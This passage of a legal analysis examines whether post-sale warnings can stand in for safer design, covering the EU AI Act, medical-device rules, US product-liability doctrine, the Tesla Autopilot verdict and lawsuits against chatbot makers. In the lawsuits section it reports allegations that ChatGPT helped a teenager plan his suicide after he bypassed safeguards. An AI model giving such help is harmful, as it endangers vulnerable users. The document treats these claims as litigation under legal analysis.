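The Medical Device Regulation would require the maker to consider both changes before relying on the warning. The risk from each hazard must be acceptable, so good results for the other 160,000 patients would not be enough to justify the misses in this group. The maker would need each group's miss rate, an estimate of what each alternative would achieve, and reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. Given the figures above, it should withhold the rating unless it can show that nurses' compliance would stay above 56%.

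Under the 2012 annexes, the maker would have had to display the warning but still calculate the risk from 160 misses, as if nobody followed it. No evidence about nurses' behaviour could have changed that number. The maker could have relied on the warning only if 160 misses were acceptable and no other measure could reduce them.

Once it applied, the AI Act would probably lead to the same result as the Regulation, since withholding the rating is technically feasible. Emergency triage is listed in Annex III, which has the earlier start date, but the software may also be a certified medical device, which would put it under the product route and its later date. The EU's coordination group for device regulators advises in its guidance on medical AI that the product route should prevail when both apply (MDCG, 2025). The Act would then apply from August 2028, although the advice concerns certification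 and was written before the dates changed. If the clinics already had the model by then, the exemption for existing systems could cover it until the maker redesigned it.

Under the Act, a provider with reason to think its system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall can take systems already in clinics out of service. If the triage model were not a medical device, a national authority that found a breach could give the provider no more than 15 working days to act. The provider could meet that deadline by withholding the rating, but not by promising to retrain the model in a year.

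The clinics, as deployers, must inform the provider and the authority and suspend a system's use if they have reason to think it may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. In the example, switching the model off for everyone would lead to 400 missed heart attacks, 80 more than leaving it unchanged. Suspending it only for women under 55 would avoid that result, but the text refers to suspending "the use of that system" and does not mention partial suspension.

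### Testing with users and monitoring after sale

Article 9 requires providers to test their systems to find the most appropriate risk measures, using metrics and thresholds set in advance. It allows tests in real-world conditions but does not always require them. The maker of the triage model could set its threshold at 56% compliance and then measure how nurses respond. The article does not specify how long the test should last. Adherence can fall faster after the first week, as it did in the app-store experiment, so a warning could pass a test lasting a few days and later fall below the threshold.

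In June 2025, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and Artificial Intelligence Board published non-binding guidance on medical AI. According to the guidance, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to apply usability engineering, which means designing a device around how its intended users work and reducing the mistakes they are likely to make. The guidance does not set a minimum rate at which users must comply with warnings.

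The guidance treats human oversight as another risk measure, subject to the same order of priority. A maker should therefore not leave a hazard in place just because a doctor can override the system. MDCG adds that intervention can also be dangerous. During surgery by a highly autonomous robot, for example, the software should not let a person intervene at a critical moment if that would put the patient at risk.

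The AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life after sale. The Act defines performance as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which does not obviously include whether users heed warnings. But the data must also let the provider check that the system still meets the high-risk requirements, which include effective human oversight. The system must keep automatic logs, which could record each warning and what the user did next. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, and could still ask for this information there.

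The Medical Device Regulation links monitoring to action more directly. A manufacturer must use what it learns after sale to revise its risk estimates and, if necessary, its protective measures. If the maker of the triage model had assumed 80% compliance and the logs showed 33%, it would have to raise its estimate of misses from 45 to 112 and reconsider whether to withhold the rating.

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act also lets regulators accept a remedy conditionally. This power applies to certain systems under the Commission's AI Office, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and it excludes medical devices. During an investigation, a company can offer commitments, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. It must reject commitments that cannot ensure effective compliance. It can reopen the case if the facts change, the company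 breaks its commitments, or the company supplied incomplete or misleading information. If a company offered a warning, the AI Office could therefore ask for evidence that it works and reopen the case if the effect faded.

### Arguments for and against accepting a warning

The main advantage of a warning is speed. The maker could add one to the triage software within days, while a retrained model needs new data, new tests and often a new review. Under the AI Act, a notified body that has certified a system must assess any change that could affect its compliance. This rule is meant to keep out bad changes, but it also delays improvements, and patients need some protection in the meantime.

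Warnings also let people outside the affected group keep a useful product. Taking the triage model away from the 160,000 patients it serves well would double the number of missed heart attacks among them, from 160 to 320. This is a strong argument against a complete recall, but a weak one against withholding the rating from the affected group, because the other patients would keep the same benefit.

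Sometimes the maker cannot make such an exception. If the model failed on patients with darker skin and the clinics did not record skin tone, the software could not identify which patients' ratings to withhold. But a nurse could see which patients the warning applied to and examine them more carefully. A specific warning might be the best measure available until the new model was ready, even if nurses followed it only some of the time.

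The first objection to the triage warnings is that their effect is uncertain. Most would be false alarms, and nurses in a crowded clinic would have good reason to skip some of them. The patients harmed when a nurse skipped a warning would never have seen it or agreed to the risk.

Accepting a warning can also weaken the incentive to redesign. If a maker is allowed to count the warning as a large reduction in risk, its documented risk is already acceptable, and it has less reason to finish the new model on time. Clinics will press the maker for a fix if it has to withhold the rating from a fifth of patients instead.

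## What liability law says about warnings added after sale

Regulators try to decide in advance whether a warning is good enough, while courts decide after an injured person sues and the maker replies that it warned of the danger. Courts also hear cases about products outside the EU's high-risk rules, including general-purpose chatbots.

### Design defects and failure to warn

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. When a product works as its maker intended but still hurts someone, the injured person can usually make two claims. In a design defect claim, they argue that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger, and that the product is not reasonably safe without that design. In a failure-to-warn claim, they argue that the maker should have told users about the danger or how to avoid it.

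If a child tips over the three-legged turkey fryer described earlier, the parents could argue that it needed a fourth leg, or that the manual should have told them to keep children away. Adding that warning to the manual answers the second argument, but the manufacturer may still be liable for the three-legged design.

For decades, some courts thought it answered both. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of US law called Restatements, which courts may adopt. Section 402A of its Second Restatement of Torts (1965) covers defective products. Under comment j to that section, a seller who gives a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded", and a product is not defective if it is safe when people follow the warning.

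Owen (2004) argues in *The Puzzle of Comment j* that those courts misread the comment. He reads it as covering only products whose dangers no design can remove, such as alcohol and medicines. A chatbot's maker might claim that its product's errors are also unavoidable, but that argument would apply only to errors that a better design could not prevent.

The Third Restatement on product liability (1998) rejects comment j. Under comment l to its section 2, a maker that can reasonably design out a risk must do so if a warning would leave a significant part of it. The stated reasons are that warnings may not reach users, and that users may be inattentive or have too little motivation to comply. If no reasonable alternative design exists, an adequate warning is normally enough.

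This rule is less strict than the AI Act's test of technical feasibility. A court deciding whether an alternative design is reasonable can consider production costs, appearance and the range of choice for consumers. The maker of a reclining car seat could therefore cite its customers' preferences, though they would not be a complete defence.

### The exploding tyre

In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court applied the new approach to a warning that everyone agreed was clear. Roberto Martinez was inflating a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch wheel when it exploded and injured him. A label on the tyre, with a picture of a worker flying through the air, told users never to combine those sizes and never to lean over a tyre while inflating it. Martinez was doing both. He knew that mixing sizes was dangerous, but a 16-inch tyre had just come off the same wheel, so he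 assumed the wheel was also 16 inches.

The family sued over the tyre's design. The edge of the tyre contained a band of steel wires that could break at its splice during fitting. A thicker single wire, wound by computer, had no such weak point. A Goodrich expert testified that on the wrong wheel the spliced band might break at 60 pounds per square inch, while the single wire would hold to at least 130. One competitor had used single wires in the same type of tyre since 1982. Goodrich adopted them for another type in 1991, a year after it made Martinez's tyre.

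The jury awarded $5.5 million in compensation, which the trial judge reduced because two other companies had settled. Goodrich appealed, arguing that a tyre with a clear warning could not be defective if it was safe for people who followed it. The Texas Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. It treated the warning as one factor for the jury to weigh, along with the safer design. A Goodrich engineer had agreed at trial that design matters more, because people may miss a warning but always encounter the design.

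Justice Nathan Hecht, writing for the dissenters, also rejected comment j but thought the majority went to the opposite extreme. He argued that the single wire would only raise the pressure at which a tyre exploded on the wrong wheel, whereas following the label would have prevented the injury. Only one other person had claimed an injury from a tyre with such a label, compared with 33 claims about Goodrich tyres without the picture. Hecht also thought it unfair for careful customers to pay higher prices to compensate careless ones.

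The number of claims is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hecht's dissent does not compare it with the number of tyres of each kind in use. He puts the labelled tyres only in the thousands, and two injuries among so few would not be a low rate. The label's main instruction also could not help someone who had mistaken the size of the wheel. Hecht's best point is that Martinez could have avoided injury just by not leaning over the tyre, and Martinez admitted he knew he shouldn't lean over it.

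Hecht, by then chief justice, wrote for the Texas Supreme Court majority in *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Matak* that a safer alternative is not enough for liability. The product's risks must also outweigh its utility, and a judge can sometimes decide that question without a jury.

### The argument over human error

The drafters of the Third Restatement cited a 1994 article by the law professor Howard Latin, which *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (Hanson and Kysar, 1999) summarises in detail. Latin argued that comment j assumes a "rational risk calculator" who reads the warning, works out the danger and chooses accordingly. He wanted courts to expect mistakes and momentary inattention instead.

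People who have often used a product without harm expect to stay safe. Buyers who find a warning inside the box tend to discount it because they have already decided the product is good. Many also think accidents happen to less careful people, and they undervalue precautions that reduce a risk without eliminating it. Latin concluded that consumers underestimate most product risks most of the time, although other errors make them overestimate danger.

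Viscusi (1996), in *Individual Rationality, Hazard Warnings, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, acknowledged many of these failings but rejected Latin's conclusion. A court should ask how much each failing weakens a particular warning for the people it is meant to reach. Warnings also preserve choice, since people who dislike a risk can avoid it while others accept it. Hecht's dissent quotes a related argument by a California court, in a case about a household cleaner, that many useful products would disappear from the market if jurors had to judge power saws and pesticides without considering their instructions.

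Viscusi conceded that some products, such as three-wheeled all-terrain vehicles, are too dangerous for a warning to be enough. He also noticed that courts penalise makers for warning too little but never for warning too much. Makers therefore add warnings to protect themselves, which can weaken the useful ones. A chatbot company faces the same incentive when it decides whether to put a disclaimer under every answer.

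The experiments on product labels support Viscusi's case-by-case approach, because some labels did harm and others were very effective. But the Third Restatement allows for that variation by letting juries weigh each warning. The argument from choice is also much weaker when the person who reads the warning is not the one who gets hurt, as when a driver ignores a reminder and hits a pedestrian.

Evidence that people ignore warnings can help either side. To win a failure-to-warn claim, an injured person must show that a proper warning would have prevented the injury. Texas courts presume that the person would have heeded it unless the maker shows otherwise. Bexis (2015), a blogger who writes from the defence side, objects that "People disregard adequate warnings all the time." A maker that proves this may defeat a claim about a missing warning, but the same evidence strengthens the argument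 that only a better design would have worked.

### Duties after the sale

Sometimes a maker learns of a danger only after selling the product. Section 10 of the Third Restatement makes a seller liable for harm caused by its failure to warn at that stage, if a reasonable seller would have warned. Four conditions must hold:

- The seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people to warn and reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
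- It can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

*Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), decided by the federal district court in New Hampshire, shows how a court applies these conditions. Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell from the back of a golf car made by Textron. The only relevant warning was on the dashboard, where somebody riding on the back would not see it. In 2003 a lawyer for the family of a man killed in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back, but the company did not add one until 2008. The judge predicted that New Hampshire would recognise a duty to warn after sale, and let the claim go forward.

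Textron argued that the people involved already knew the danger. The judge replied that the test is what a reasonable seller would assume, and that the dashboard warning suggested Textron thought users did not know. A chatbot company that argues everyone knows chatbots make mistakes could face the same reply, because its own disclaimer suggests that some users need to be told.

Makers usually have no duty to recall a product. Under Section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall only if it acts unreasonably after the government specifically orders a recall or after the seller volunteers to carry one out. Bexis (2024) lists decisions from dozens of states that reject a broader duty. One reason is that makers would pay heavily for improving their products if every safety improvement created a duty to recall older ones. Another is that agencies can gather better data than a court on whether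 a recall is worthwhile.

Together, these rules favour warning-only fixes, because once a product is in use, the maker may have to warn its owners but usually need not repair it. Even after a warning, the maker can still be liable for a design that was defective when it sold the product. A plaintiff suing Tesla might also argue that the company took on the Autopilot recall and then carried it out unreasonably.

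A maker may also worry that fixing a product will look like admitting fault. US federal courts therefore do not let a plaintiff use a later safety measure to prove an earlier defect, although they may admit it for other purposes. At the time of the Martinez case, Texas did not give makers this protection in strict liability claims, so the jury heard about Goodrich's later redesign of other tyres.

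### Products their makers can still change

The Restatement's drafters thought warnings after sale were "invariably costly". Bryant Walker Smith argues in *Proximity-Driven Liability* (2013) that connected products undermine this assumption. Their makers can monitor how people use them, identify the users and message each one, so all four conditions in section 10 become easier to meet.

Remote updates also weaken the case against a duty to repair. In an invented example, a flaw will cause 20 serious injuries among a million devices already sold, and each injury does $5 million of harm. Recalling every device for repair at $150 each would cost $150 million, more than the $100 million of harm. A remote software fix costs $10 million to develop and test, and prevents 16 injuries. A warning costs $1 million and prevents four. The fix avoids $60 million more harm than the warning, for an extra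 $9 million.

Despite this arithmetic, a court could follow section 11 and leave repairs to regulators. Updates can also cause injuries. *The Internet of Torts* (Crootof, 2019) examines harm that occurs when a company remotely changes or disables a working car, alarm or medical implant. Some Replika users became distressed when their companion began to behave erratically, so a duty to update would have to include a duty to test.

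The distinction between a product's sale and the period after it may hardly apply to a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers. *Products Liability Revolution* (Peck, 2022) describes connected products as never leaving the maker's "remote but ever-present hands". Every conversation uses a version that the company has chosen to keep running. An injured user could therefore challenge the design of that version, without relying on a duty to recall an old one. A developer that has released its model's weights is closer to a traditional manufacturer, because it cannot change other people's copies.

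### The new EU directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) addresses updates directly. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm, which could matter in claims about chatbots.

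Courts must consider a product's labelling and instructions. But according to the directive's introductory text, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. This is close to comment l, although the directive does not require the injured person to prove that a safer design existed.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a software update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The directive does not itself require anyone to issue updates, and a manufacturer is not responsible when an owner fails to install one it has supplied. Releasing a better version does not prove that the old one was defective.

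Suppose a company learns that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and only adds a warning banner, even though it could block the advice. If the chatbot then injures someone, the company could not escape liability by showing that the chatbot was safe when it was released. A court would consider the banner as only one factor in deciding whether the chatbot was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

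### The Tesla verdict

*Benavides v. Tesla* tested whether a warning was enough when a design relied on the driver's attention. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV (Claims Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

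Tesla blamed the driver, McGee. It had told drivers to stay attentive, and he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's braking. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off roads it was not designed for and warned drivers better.

Judge Beth Bloom left both the design and the warnings for a jury to assess. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, she mentioned in her opinion a 2016 Tesla video that tells viewers the person in the driver's seat is there only for legal reasons. Such advertising makes a warning less credible because it implies that the instruction to pay attention is a formality.

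On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by a defence law firm, describes the verdict as the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

The driver's share of the blame saved Tesla about $86 million in compensation. A warning can therefore help a maker even when it does not defeat the claim, because it supports the argument that the user was more at fault. The verdict does not show how much Tesla's warnings affected the split. Under the new EU directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a third party also contributed to the harm. In a similar European case, Tesla would owe the bystanders full compensation and could then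 try to recover part of it from the driver.

In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla's appeal was pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed a brief in which business groups object to a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Florida considered a bill to limit the liability of companies that make such driving systems. Electrek reports that it failed in March, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

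### The chatbot lawsuits

Families suing chatbot companies first have to show that product liability law applies. Reed Smith's *Courts redefining software as product generates new risks* explains that many US courts have rejected product liability claims over software because it is intangible and companies often license it rather than sell it, though some courts are now reconsidering.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old Character.AI user who died by suicide sued the company and Google. The app displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, and treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The judge did not decide whether the notice was an adequate warning, and no jury weighed the notice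 against the design, because the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle the case.

OpenAI has relied more openly on what it told users. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT helped their son plan his suicide, and they claim design defect and failure to warn. OpenAI replied that he had broken its terms of use, which require a parent's permission for users under 18 and forbid bypassing safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In a statement quoted by ThePrint, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming the teenager for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

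Terms of use are a weak warning because few people read them and a teenager's misuse of a chatbot is foreseeable. ChatGPT's usual notice that it can make mistakes concerns accuracy, not the danger the parents allege. The crisis referrals are better evidence for OpenAI because they appeared during the relevant conversations, with instructions for the user. But if ChatGPT repeated a referral 100 times and then continued the conversation, a jury could also see the repetition as proof that OpenAI needed to do something else.

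Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the parents' allegation that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Proving this would help them show that a safer design was feasible. OpenAI could answer that recognising a crisis is harder than recognising a request for song lyrics, and that ending the conversation might leave a distressed user alone.

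In February 2026 the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together *Raine* and other California suits against OpenAI. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate case about a man who killed his mother and himself. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the judge found the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims. That decision was not about whether warnings were adequate, and no court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI's disclaimers are a defence.

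The families' failure-to-warn and design claims could affect the product differently. McGuireWoods (2025) describes a suit over the death of Zane Shamblin, whose family says OpenAI failed to warn that ChatGPT's humanlike manner hid its limits and encouraged people to use it in place of human support. If families won only on claims like this, OpenAI's cheapest response would be to add another notice. *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), filed in June, again includes design claims, and a win on those would give OpenAI a reason to change how ChatGPT behaves.
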